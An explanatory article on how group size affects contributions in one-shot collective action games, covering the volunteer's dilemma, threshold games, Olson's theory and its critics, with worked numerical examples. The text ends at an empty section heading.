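# Group size and one-shot collective action: how the number of participants affects contribution

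## The question and the games used to study it

Collective action is an effort by members of a group to obtain something that benefits the whole group, including members who did not help. Economists call the result a public good if, like a flood warning, nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Each person therefore has a reason to let others contribute, and someone who enjoys the good without contributing is called a free rider. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups serve their common interests less well than smaller ones, and social scientists have debated the effect of group size ever since.

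Suppose the power fails on a street at night. The electricity company will send a crew as soon as one resident phones, but calling means twenty minutes on hold, and nobody can tell whether a neighbour has already called. The question "Do larger groups contribute less?" could compare a street of 30 people with a street of 3 on the contribution rate (how likely each resident is to call), total contributions (how many calls the company receives), or the provision probability (how likely the power is to come back). The answer can depend on which measure is used.

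| | 3 residents, each calls with probability 50% | 30 residents, each calls with probability 10% | 30 residents, each calls with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of calls | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one call | 87.5% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

On the small street, the chance that none of the three residents calls is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If residents of the large street are only a fifth as likely to call, at 10% each, the chance that none of the 30 calls is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The power is therefore more likely to come back on the large street, even though the contribution rate is much lower. If that rate drops further, to 5%, the company can expect as many calls as from the small street, but the large street is more likely to stay dark because the number of calls varies more around its average and is more often zero.

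Self-interested behavior can also make the contribution rate fall while provision improves as groups grow. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a situation in which the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer. When the cost is low enough, a larger group weakens each person's incentive to volunteer but raises the chance that at least one person does.

### What "one-shot" leaves out

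A game is one-shot if people play it once and nobody can react later to what the others did. This rules out several things that sustain cooperation in ordinary life. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, name reciprocity, reputation and punishment as effects of repeated interaction. People also cannot learn from earlier rounds, which matters when interpreting experiments. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of laboratory work, reports that people start out giving about half of what would be best for the group and give less as the rounds go by.

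Results from repeated games may be a poor guide to single decisions. The University of Innsbruck's *One-time Cooperation Decisions Unaffected by Increased Benefits to Society* describes more than 2,000 observations from one-shot public goods experiments. Cooperation was substantial and stayed stable when the experimenters changed the ratio of costs to benefits. Studies of repeated interaction had reported much larger responses to such changes.

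Few real situations are strictly one-shot, because the people involved usually meet again. The nearest cases involve strangers or choices that nobody else can observe, such as a driver who passes a fallen tree and could report it, a witness to an accident in a crowd, or a voter in a secret ballot. In *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie and Franzen give the examples of a bystander deciding whether to help a victim, a committee member whether to cast a veto, and a company whether to develop a new product. The bystander fits best, because committee members and companies usually deal with each other afterwards. In *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, Franzen (1995) argued that some social dilemmas are close enough to one-shot to be modelled that way, and compared four one-shot games experimentally.

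### Games in which contributing never pays

Theorists usually predict what people will do in such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for the group. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma it is bad, because each player always earns more by not contributing, although everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) uses a version in which a contributor pays a cost c to create a larger benefit b, which the other n − 1 members split equally.

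| Own choice | Payoff when j of the other members contribute |
|---|---|
| Contribute | b × j/(n − 1) − c |
| Do not contribute | b × j/(n − 1) |

A player earns c more by not contributing, whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for nobody to contribute, which leaves everyone with zero, although each would earn b − c if everyone contributed.

In the linear public goods game people choose how much to give. Each starts with an endowment y and puts some amount x into a common pool, and every unit in the pool returns a fixed amount m to every member. This m is the marginal per-capita return. A player's payoff is

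y − x + m × (sum of all contributions), with m between 1/n and 1.

Each unit contributed returns less than a unit to the giver, because m is below 1, but more than a unit to the group as a whole, because m is above 1/n. In Ledyard's introductory example, four students have $5 each, and an experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them, so m is 0.5. A student who gives a dollar gets 50 cents back, and the other three together receive $1.50. If all four give everything, each leaves with $10. If one keeps his $5 while the rest give theirs, he leaves with $12.50 and the others with $7.50 each.

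The name "N-person prisoner's dilemma" covers more than one game, so two articles on group size in "the N-person prisoner's dilemma" may be about games that change in different ways when the group grows. The linear public goods game is one example, because giving nothing is always the better choice for the individual. Archetti and Scheuring use the name for a game with exactly the linear game's payoff rule.

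### Games in which a contribution can pay

Successive contributions to many public goods add different amounts of benefit. Archetti and Scheuring show how a two-person game depends on what the first contribution is worth and how much the second adds. The figures below apply their scheme to a contribution that costs 1, and each entry is one player's own payoff.

| Game | Worth of first contribution to each player | Added by second | Both contribute | Only I contribute | Only the other contributes | Neither |
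|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Assurance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player is worse off for contributing whether or not the other player contributes. In the chicken game, a player is better off contributing only if the other does not, while in the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, a player is better off contributing only if the other does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* extends chicken and the stag hunt to larger groups. In many-person chicken, contributing is the better choice when few others contribute and the worse choice when most do. The reverse is true in the many-person stag hunt.

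In a threshold game, the good requires a fixed number of contributors. If at least k of the n members pay the cost c, everyone receives a benefit, here set at 1. If fewer pay, those who paid lose their money and nobody receives the benefit. The cost lies between 0 and 1.

| Own choice | Fewer than k − 1 others contribute | Exactly k − 1 others contribute | k or more others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
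| Contribute | −c | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Contributing raises the player's payoff only in the middle column, where the player is pivotal, meaning their contribution decides whether the group obtains the good. In the left column, the group fails to obtain the good even if the player contributes, and in the right column, it obtains the good without the player's contribution.

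The power cut is a threshold game with k = 1, known as the volunteer's dilemma. The left column disappears, so a caller gets 1 − c for certain, while a resident who doesn't call gets 1 if somebody else does and 0 otherwise. When k = n, the right column disappears because nobody can free-ride when everyone's contribution is needed, and the result is an assurance game. Bolle and Spiller illustrate the first case with a shared printer that has run out of toner, where only one person has to get their hands dirty replacing it, and the second with a cartel that stays secret only if every member keeps quiet.

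### Equilibria in which everyone does the same

The volunteer's dilemma has a Nash equilibrium for each resident, in which that person calls and the others do not. These equilibria avoid redundant calls, but 30 people who cannot consult one another have no way to agree on who should call. Much of the theory of group size therefore uses the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone contributes with the same probability p and nobody gains by changing it. Individuals need not randomize, because p can also be the share of contributors in a large population from which groups form at random, as it is in Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*.

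People are willing to either contribute or not only if both choices give the same average payoff. In the chicken game above, this happens at p = 0.5. A player who contributes then earns either 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. A player who does not contribute earns either 1.5 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 0.75.

In a threshold game the condition is that the chance of being pivotal equals the cost. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, write it as

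C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = c,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from the other n − 1. Take a group of three that needs two contributors, with a cost of 0.2. A player is pivotal when exactly one of the other two contributes, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives two answers, p = 0.89 and p = 0.11. A third equilibrium is that nobody contributes, since a lone contribution would achieve nothing. Nöldeke and Peña concentrate on the highest of the three. It gives everyone the largest expected payoff, and it is stable if people drift towards whichever choice has been paying better. The equilibrium at 0.11 is unstable, and a small push sends the group up to 0.89 or down to zero.

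### What changes when a group grows

Adding people to a group always changes something else about the game. With two people, cooperation can mean paying a cost c to give the other person a benefit b. With more people, as Capraro and Barcelo (2015) point out in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, it is unclear whether each of the others gets b or they all share it. Researchers have to choose between these, and their choice affects the result.

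Suppose Ledyard's group grows from 4 students to 40. If each dollar contributed still returns 50 cents to every member, it is worth $20 to the group instead of $2, and the giver still loses 50 cents. Everyone would go home with $100 if all gave everything. If the experimenter instead keeps doubling the pool, full contribution still pays each student $10, but each dollar returns only 5 cents to the giver, who loses 95 cents. A student who keeps his $5 while all the others give theirs would then leave with $14.75, up from $12.50 in the group of 4.

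In Barcelo and Capraro's prisoner's dilemma, a contribution costs 10 cents and creates a fixed benefit of 30 cents, which is divided among the other players. In a pair, the other person receives all 30 cents; in a group of eleven, ten people receive 3 cents each. The cost of contributing and each player's gain from full cooperation are the same at every group size, but in a larger group each recipient gets much less from any one contribution. They expected larger groups to contribute more in the public goods game, where the gain from full cooperation grows with group size, and less in the prisoner's dilemma, where the same gain requires more people to cooperate. Neither expectation follows from Nash equilibrium with purely selfish players, who contribute nothing in either game at any group size.

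*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) holds more constant across group sizes than most studies do. In its repeated games, a player's payoff depends on the fraction of the others who cooperate. A player therefore earns the same in groups of two and of nine when everyone cooperates, when nobody does, when only that player cooperates, and when only that player defects. Uncertainty about the other players still increases with group size because there are more of them.

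In threshold games, the required number of contributors can stay fixed or rise with group size. Reporting a power cut takes one call however many people live on the street, while a cartel needs one more member to stay silent for each member it admits. Peña and colleagues study tasks of the cartel kind, which succeed as long as no more than a set number of people shirk. Suppose the earlier group of three, which needs two contributors at a cost of 0.2, grows to ten. Either two contributors are still enough, or the group can still tolerate only one shirker and needs nine contributors. Solving the pivotality condition for the highest equilibrium gives the following results.

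| | 2 of 3 needed | 2 of 10 needed | 9 of 10 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | 89% | 27% | 97% |
| Expected number of contributors | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Provision probability | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Expected payoff per person | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Enlarging the group from three to ten cuts the contribution rate by more than two thirds if two contributors are still required, but raises it if nine are required. When two are required, the expected number of contributors hardly changes while the chance of success drops by 17 percentage points, so a study that counted only contributions would miss the lower chance of success. When nine are required, people contribute more because each is more likely to be pivotal, though they end up slightly worse off than in the group of three. The high contribution rate is also harder to reach. If people move gradually towards the choice with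 the higher payoff, a population playing in groups of three reaches the high equilibrium from any starting share of contributors above 11%. In groups of ten that need nine, the starting share must exceed 73%, and below that contributions die out.

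## Olson's argument and models in which every contribution adds to the good

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if all of them are rational and would gain from success. Many social scientists had previously assumed that they would, much as one person acts to further a private interest.

Olson's example is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. An owner who pays for lobbying bears the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the group's gain. The group gains whenever another $100 of lobbying brings in more than $100 in rebates. But with four equal owners, each receives a quarter of the rebates, so an owner will spend the $100 only if it brings the group at least $400. With 40 equal owners, it has to bring the group at least $4,000.

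Some groups, which Olson called "privileged", obtain the good anyway because one member gains enough from it to justify paying the entire cost alone. The owner of a vast estate may gain from lobbying even if nobody else helps, and once he has paid for as much lobbying as he wants, the cottage owners have no reason to pay for more. Olson described this as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He expected groups with unequal members to do better than groups of the same size with identical members.

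Olson also thought that contributions become less noticeable as groups grow. In a group of moderate size, members notice when one of them stops paying, because their own costs go up, and they may stop too. Fear of this can keep people paying. In a very large group, which Olson called "latent", nobody notices a missing contribution, so nobody reacts to it. Organising costs also rise with group size, since more people have to communicate and bargain over who pays. Neither these reactions nor the cost of organising matters in a one-shot game without agreements, so the only one of Olson's reasons that applies there is the shrinking share of the benefit.

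### Falling short and providing less

Olson concluded that a larger group falls further short of the best amount of the good and is less likely to obtain any of it. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, distinguished this growing shortfall from a fall in the absolute amount provided, and showed that larger groups do not necessarily provide a smaller absolute amount.

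A tax rebate shows that a member's fraction of the group's gain can fall while his own gain stays the same. Suppose that $100 of lobbying wins a rebate worth $75 to each owner, however many owners there are. Four owners gain $300 in total, and 40 gain $3,000. An owner who lobbies receives a quarter of the gain in the smaller group and a fortieth in the larger one, but he receives $75 in both, so his reason to lobby is equally strong. The larger group loses more if he does nothing. His reward shrinks as the group grows only if the owners have to divide a fixed sum.

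Olson considered this case in a footnote. He imagined a good so cheap that one member of a small group would buy it alone, and then supposed that millions of people joined the group without raising the good's cost. The original buyer would still buy it, so the large group would have a little of the good. Olson called the case "surely empirically trivial" because he assumed that the goods large groups want usually cost more than they are worth to any single member. His claim that very large groups normally obtain nothing depends on this assumption about cost.

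### When everyone enjoys the whole good

In Chamberlin's model, unlike in the linear public goods game, the first units of the good are worth more to a member than they cost. The same is true of the similar model in McGuire (1974), *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*.

Suppose each member has 120 to divide between private spending and a gift to the common good, and ranks outcomes by multiplying private spending by the total of all gifts. A member who expects the others to give R in total, and who gives g, gets

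(120 − g) × (g + R).

The two factors add up to 120 + R, so their product is largest when they are equal. The member's best response is therefore g = (120 − R)/2, or nothing if R is above 120. If the others together give 20 more, the member gives 10 less. When all n members give the same amount, R = (n − 1)g, so g = 120/(n + 1). The group would do best if everyone gave 60, whatever its size.

| Members | Each gives | Total given | Best total for the group | Total as share of the best |
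|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 67% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 660 | 17% |
| 119 | 1 | 119 | 7,140 | 1.7% |

As the group grows, each person's gift falls towards zero while the total rises towards 120. Olson was right that the shortfall from the optimal amount grows very large, but wrong that larger groups provide less of the good. Members are also better off in larger groups. In the group of 11, each keeps 110 for private spending and has 110 of the common good, while a person alone has 60 of each.

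Lancaster (1996), in *Mixing Government with Voluntaryism*, credits Chamberlin and McGuire with the general result that, as a group of identical members grows, individual gifts fall less than in proportion to the growth in numbers, so the total keeps rising, at a decreasing rate. This requires that people want more of both the private and the public good as they become richer. Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, found that the total also rises in McGuire's model when members have different preferences, under an assumption about those preferences that he considered reasonable.

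The total rises because of what Chamberlin calls an income effect. Someone who receives 20 units of the good from others is effectively 20 units richer, and spends part of that on private things and part on the good. Chamberlin points out that Olson left this effect out, which amounts to assuming that a member cuts his own gift by the full 20. Under that assumption, the total stays the same however many people join.

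Chamberlin added a "congestion" effect that works against the income effect. Olson had already distinguished "inclusive" goods, which newcomers can enjoy without taking anything from existing members, from "exclusive" ones, such as a high market price, where each sale by one firm is a sale lost to another. Chamberlin found that provision rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones.

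A second example isolates congestion. Each member's payoff is 20 times the square root of the amount of the good they enjoy, minus what they give, so there is no income effect. If everyone enjoys the whole good, the total given is 100 at every group size. If members have to divide it equally, the total is 100/n, or 25 in a group of four and 2.5 in a group of 40. The effect of dividing the good depends on preferences, though. With the multiplied preferences of the first example, dividing the good would leave every gift unchanged, and the total would still rise with group size while each member's portion shrank.

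Chamberlin describes his model as a process in which people adjust to one another's past gifts, but he notes that it ends at the equilibrium of a noncooperative game. His results therefore apply to one-shot decisions if people correctly predict what others will give.

### Who still gives in a very large group

Real groups have richer and poorer members, and this changes who gives. In the first example, each giver's private spending equals the total of all gifts. People therefore give the part of their income above that total, and those with incomes below it give nothing. An example of a mixed group is one with equal numbers of people on incomes of 80, 100 and 120.

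| Group | Total given | Gift at income 80 | Gift at income 100 | Gift at income 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 75 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 6 people | 88 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| 30 people | 109 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

As the group grows, the total rises past one income after another, and people with those incomes stop giving. With only three income levels, a third of the group always keeps giving. If incomes vary from person to person, people keep dropping out, and Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction who give shrinks to zero. Lancaster adds that the same happens if people differ in how much they want the good, and only those who want it most still give.

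Andreoni regarded this as evidence against the model. In a later survey, *Charitable Giving*, Andreoni (2007) noted that almost 70% of American households report giving to charity, whereas the theory predicts a fraction close to zero. Many economists now assume that people also get some private satisfaction, called "warm glow", from the act of giving. Echazu and Nocetti (2015), in *Charitable giving*, argue that altruism alone can explain the figures. In their model, donors care about many possible recipients who each need a fixed amount of help, such as a treatment for malnutrition, so a further gift can still help another person when many others have given.

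### When sharing the good costs more

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued that the effect of group size depends on whether the good costs more when more people share it. A good has "jointness of supply" if its cost is the same for any number of users, as with a bridge.

Oliver and Marwell's example of a good without jointness is a university department whose computer terminals must be open to all its members. They calculate that a $500 terminal improves its buyer's own access by a tenth in a department of 10 and by a hundredth in a department of 100. For the purchase to be worthwhile, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one. Olson's argument works here, but they had to invent the open-access rule to make the example work, and they think few real public goods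 resemble it. The cost that matters is the cost to the people who act. Cleaning up after 1,000 polluters costs more than cleaning up after ten, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters pay may cost the same in both cases.

With full jointness, a larger group is more likely to include somebody willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine universities deciding whether to join BITNET, an early computer network. At each university, one user with enough interest and grant money must pay the whole fee. If 1% of users have both, the chance that a university has at least one such user is about 10% with 10 users, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

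Oliver and Marwell hold the 1% fixed in this calculation. They treat each person's willingness to pay as given, so nobody holds back in the hope that another user will pay. A strategic user might hold back, and would have more reason to do so at a university with 1,000 users, where ten others probably have the money. If the share of willing payers fell from 1% to 0.1% as the number of users rose from 10 to 100, the chance of joining the network would not improve. Jointness removes the division of the benefit as a reason why large groups might fail, but it does not remove free riding.

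Oliver and Marwell's second point concerns the "critical mass", the set of contributors who together can pay for the good. Suppose computer users want a $125 program and are willing to give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the program, whatever the size of the group. But if some would give more than others, fewer people are needed in a larger group, because it contains more unusually generous or wealthy people.

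| Users | Everyone would give $5 | Amounts spread evenly around $5 | A few would give far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

These are the fewest people who could pay for the program, and the seven biggest givers among 10,000 users still have to find one another and agree to pay. Oliver and Marwell answer that wealthy people tend to know other wealthy people, and activists other activists. That is plausible for a social movement, but it relies on communication, which a one-shot game rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that even after finding one another, the members of such a subgroup face a collective action problem of their own. Oliver and Marwell also concede to Olson that collective action will generally fail in groups of every size if everyone's interest and resources are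 equally small.

### Groups that compete for a prize

Many groups compete with a rival group for something, such as a subsidy or a change in the law. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups whose members each choose how much effort to contribute. A group's chance of winning is its share of all groups' total effort. The prize may have a public part, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, which they divide equally. Each member weighs the expected prize against the burden of his own effort.

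The outcome depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. When groups of 10 and 40 compete for a private prize, each member of the larger group stands to win only a quarter as much. If cost rises with the square of effort, doubling your effort doubles the cost of your next hour, so members of the larger group each put in a quarter as much effort. The two groups then produce the same total and have equal chances of winning. If cost rises with the cube of effort, members of the larger group each put in half as much effort, and the larger group has the advantage. Solving Esteban and Ray's equilibrium condition for these two groups gives the larger group's chance of winning.

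| Cost of effort | Members divide the prize | Every member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to effort | 20% | 50% |
| Rises with the square of effort | 50% | 67% |
| Rises with the cube of effort | 61% | 72% |

Esteban and Ray say that larger groups are more effective whenever costs rise at least as steeply as a quadratic. But if the cost is exactly quadratic and the prize is wholly private, their equations imply that group size makes no difference. Any steeper cost, or any public element in the prize, makes the larger group more effective. With flatter costs, the public element has to be bigger. If cost rises with effort to the power of 1.5, for instance, it is enough for half of each member's potential gain to come from the public part.

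Olson's prediction holds most clearly in the top left of the table, where costs are proportional to effort and members divide the prize. Esteban and Ray think proportional costs are realistic for a lobby that can borrow freely at a fixed interest rate. Proportional costs are less realistic when people contribute time, because each hour given up leaves fewer for everything else, or when poor people contribute money they cannot easily borrow.

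A better chance of winning need not make members better off. When a group of 10 and a group of 40 compete for a private prize worth 100, with quadratic costs, each group wins half the time, but the expected payoff per member is about 4.9 in the smaller group and 1.2 in the larger. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups always do worse when the prize is wholly private and better when it is wholly public.

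### What survives of Olson's claim

Olson's claim about the growing shortfall has held up well. Lancaster shows that self-interested people give less than would be best for the group, and that this shortfall widens as the group grows because each giver ignores the benefit to more people. In his model, the shortfall disappears completely only if everyone values the other members' benefit as much as their own.

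The claim that larger groups provide less holds only under further conditions. It can hold when newcomers reduce what existing members receive or raise the cost of the good, and in contests over a divided prize when the cost of effort rises slowly. It fails for a pure public good whose first units are worth buying for at least one member. High start-up costs can prevent provision, but Chamberlin points out that if a group cannot meet them without cooperating, its size is not the reason. If a good costs $1,000 to start and is worth $50 to each person, no one will buy it alone, whether the group has 30 members or 3,000. Laboratory results fit this narrower reading of Olson. Isaac and Walker (1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return from a contribution fell, but found no effect of numbers alone.

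## Models in which a set number of contributors is enough

In the models so far, every contribution adds something to the good. Many goods, however, are provided only if enough people contribute. For example, a street party might need three organisers and not happen at all with two. Free riding is still tempting, but members have a reason to contribute if they expect to be pivotal, meaning that the good will be provided only if they contribute. The effect of group size therefore depends largely on how often members expect to be pivotal.

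### One volunteer

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the case where one volunteer is enough, as in the power cut. Volunteering costs c, and the good is worth b to each member, where b > c.

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where p is each person's chance of volunteering, volunteering and holding back pay equally well on average. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two are equal when

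b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹], or (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)),

and the chance that nobody at all volunteers is

(1 − p)ⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

The next table works this out for a cost equal to a quarter of the benefit.

| Group size | Chance that a given person volunteers | Expected number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.50 | 6.3% |
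| 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 1.45 | 18.9% |
| 9 | 16% | 1.43 | 21.0% |
| 12 | 12% | 1.42 | 22.0% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.39 | 24.7% |

Few people would be surprised that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, calls the result in the last column unintuitive. Help would be more likely in a larger group if everyone kept volunteering at the same rate as in a smaller one.

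This happens because people in equilibrium are indifferent between volunteering and holding back, which requires the chance that all the others hold back to be c/b, here 25%, whatever the size of the group. The group goes without the good only if the remaining person also holds back. In a pair, that person volunteers three times out of four, which cuts the chance of failure from 25% to 6%. In a group of 12, that person volunteers about one time in eight, so the chance of failure only drops to 22%.

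The chance of failure never rises above c/b, the ratio of the cost of volunteering to the benefit, so large groups still usually complete low-cost tasks. If volunteering costs 1% of the benefit, a group of a million people fails at most 1% of the time. Most of the increase in failure occurs while groups are still small. If volunteering costs 25% of the benefit, going from 2 to 6 people raises the chance of failure by about 13 percentage points, and going from 6 to 100 adds only another 6.

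Diekmann pointed out that the mixed equilibrium gives people a low payoff. Each person's expected payoff is b − c at every group size, which they could have secured by volunteering. In the equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers, the group always gets the good, and its members' payoffs total nb − c. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.25, the total for a group of 12 is 11.75 if exactly one person volunteers, compared with an expected total of 9 in the mixed equilibrium.

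When volunteers lower one another's costs, as in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, the mixed equilibrium can be better for the group than having exactly one volunteer, at some cost levels.

### Different costs, uncertain effort and unknown numbers

The rising chance of failure depends on everyone having the same cost. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) consider people who each know only their own cost. In their example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person volunteers if their cost is below a cutoff equal to the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else volunteers. Solving this condition for a benefit of 0.8 gives these results.

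| Group size | Highest cost at which people volunteer | Provision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 99% |

A person alone acts whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. In a pair, each person sometimes leaves the job to the other, so the good is less likely to be provided. As the group grows further, the probability of provision rises towards certainty. The chance that all the others hold back still equals a cost divided by the benefit, but the relevant cost is now that of the person at the cutoff. A large group almost certainly includes people whose cost of volunteering is close to zero, so the cutoff falls towards zero, and so does the chance that nobody volunteers.

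In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) show that in this version nobody's expected payoff falls as the group grows, whatever their own cost, and that people with high costs gain. As the group grows without limit, everyone's expected payoff approaches what a person with the lowest possible cost would get alone.

The optimistic result depends heavily on that lowest cost. If nobody's cost can be below 0.2 and the benefit is 0.8, the cutoff settles at 0.2 and a very large group fails a quarter of the time, just as it does when everyone's cost is 0.2. The result therefore fits a phone call better than a river rescue, which is dangerous for everybody.

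Provision can also rise with group size if volunteering does not guarantee success. In Ginzburg (2025), *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, voters search for a fact, and anyone who finds it passes it on to their contacts. Voters with more contacts search less, because somebody else may find the fact. They stop when another minute of searching is no longer worth the effort. If the fact is easy, so that most searchers who find it do so quickly, another minute early in the search has a good chance of success. Stopping early then makes sense only if somebody else has very probably found the fact already. More contacts therefore leave voters better informed about easy facts, but worse informed about hard facts, which take long searches.

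The models so far assume that everyone knows how many others there are, but a driver passing a fallen tree doesn't know this. *Volunteering under population uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2018) shows, in theory and in an experiment, that uncertainty about the number of players makes people volunteer more. Suppose that volunteering costs a quarter of the benefit and that each person knows there are two others. In equilibrium, each person volunteers half the time, and the chance that neither of the others acts is 25%. Now suppose instead that each person thinks it equally likely that there is one other or that there are three. If everyone still volunteered half the time, the chance that no one else acts would be 50% in the first case and 12.5% in the second, or 31% on average. The average rises because having one fewer person raises the chance by more than having one extra person lowers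 it. This makes volunteering the better choice, so people volunteer more often, and in the new equilibrium each person does so about 58% of the time.

### Two or more contributors

Nöldeke and Peña studied threshold games in which everyone has the same cost and the good needs a fixed number of contributors greater than one. They proved that in the best symmetric equilibrium, the contribution rate, the probability that the good is provided and each member's expected payoff all fall as the group grows. The following figures are for a good that needs two contributors, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.3.

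| Group size | Contribution rate | Expected number of contributors | Provision probability | Expected payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 2.4 | 91% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 | 74% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 63% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 54% | 0.54 |
| Limit | 0% | 1.8 | 53% | 0.53 |

The decline is steeper than in the volunteer's dilemma, and here the members' payoffs fall too. In equilibrium, the chance that exactly one other person contributes equals the cost, 30%, at every group size. As the group grows from three to ten, the chance that two or more others contribute falls from 67% to 57%, and the chance that none does rises from 3% to 13%. When many people each contribute rarely, the number of contributors varies more, so it often falls short if the average is only just high enough.

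Provision can also collapse altogether. The highest possible chance of being pivotal falls as the group grows, and once it is below the cost of contributing, nobody contributes. In the same game with a cost of 0.4, a group of three obtains the good 81% of the time and a group of seven 37% of the time. In a group of eight, the chance of being pivotal cannot exceed 39.7%, so the only remaining symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. In an example from Nöldeke and Peña, with six contributors needed and a cost of 0.2, groups of more than 22 never obtain the good.

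A larger group can have more contributors on average and still be less likely to provide the good. If the cost of contributing is 0.05 and the good again needs two contributors, the expected number of contributors rises from 2.9 in a group of three to 4.5 in a very large group, but the probability that the good is provided falls from 99.8% to 94%. Nöldeke and Peña show that in large groups the expected number of contributors rises with group size whenever the cost is low enough, which for a threshold of two means below about 0.11.

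Nöldeke and Peña find that these results also hold if contributors get a refund when too few people contribute, at least when the cost of contributing is low enough for groups of every size to sustain some contributions. The results differ in the lower, unstable equilibrium, where payoffs rise with group size and provision can increase or decrease.

Suppose the number of members in this game follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and nobody learns the actual number. The expected number of contributors and the provision probability then stay at their limiting values, here 1.8 and 53%, whether the group averages 20 members or 20,000.

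### A set number of shirkers

Peña and colleagues use the name "shirker's dilemma" for tasks that, like the cartel's, fail if more than a fixed number of people shirk. Another of their examples is a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees leave weak points by ignoring security instructions. A firm that hires more staff then needs more careful employees, because the number of careless ones it can have without being attacked stays the same.

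When a group can succeed with at most one shirker, the contribution rate in the better of the two stable equilibria rises with group size and approaches 100%. A group of three then needs two contributors, so at a cost of 0.3 the rate is again 82%. It rises to 95% in a group of ten and 99.5% in a group of 100. If the group of 100 needed only two contributors, the rate would be 1.8%.

In this example, the probability of provision stays at about 91%. Peña and colleagues prove that adding a member raises this probability when the cost is low enough and lowers it when the cost is close to the highest level at which anyone would contribute. With one shirker allowed, going from three people to a very large group raises the probability from 99.2% to 99.4% at a cost of 0.1, and lowers it from 87% to 84% at a cost of 0.35. Allowing more shirkers can make provision less likely. At a cost of 0.1, very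 large groups succeed 99.4% of the time if one shirker is allowed and 93.7% if four are, because people shirk more when more shirking is allowed.

Members are always worse off in a larger group. In a very large group nearly everyone pays, so the expected payoff is the provision probability minus the full cost. At a cost of 0.3, the expected payoff falls from 0.67 in a group of three to 0.61 in a very large group.

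The good equilibrium also gets harder to reach as groups grow. At a cost of 0.3, the share of people who contribute at the outset must exceed 18% in groups of three, 80% in groups of ten and 98% in groups of 100. Large groups in this game could therefore cooperate almost completely or not at all, and the model gives little reason to expect almost complete cooperation unless people already cooperate for some other reason.

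### When the required number grows with the group

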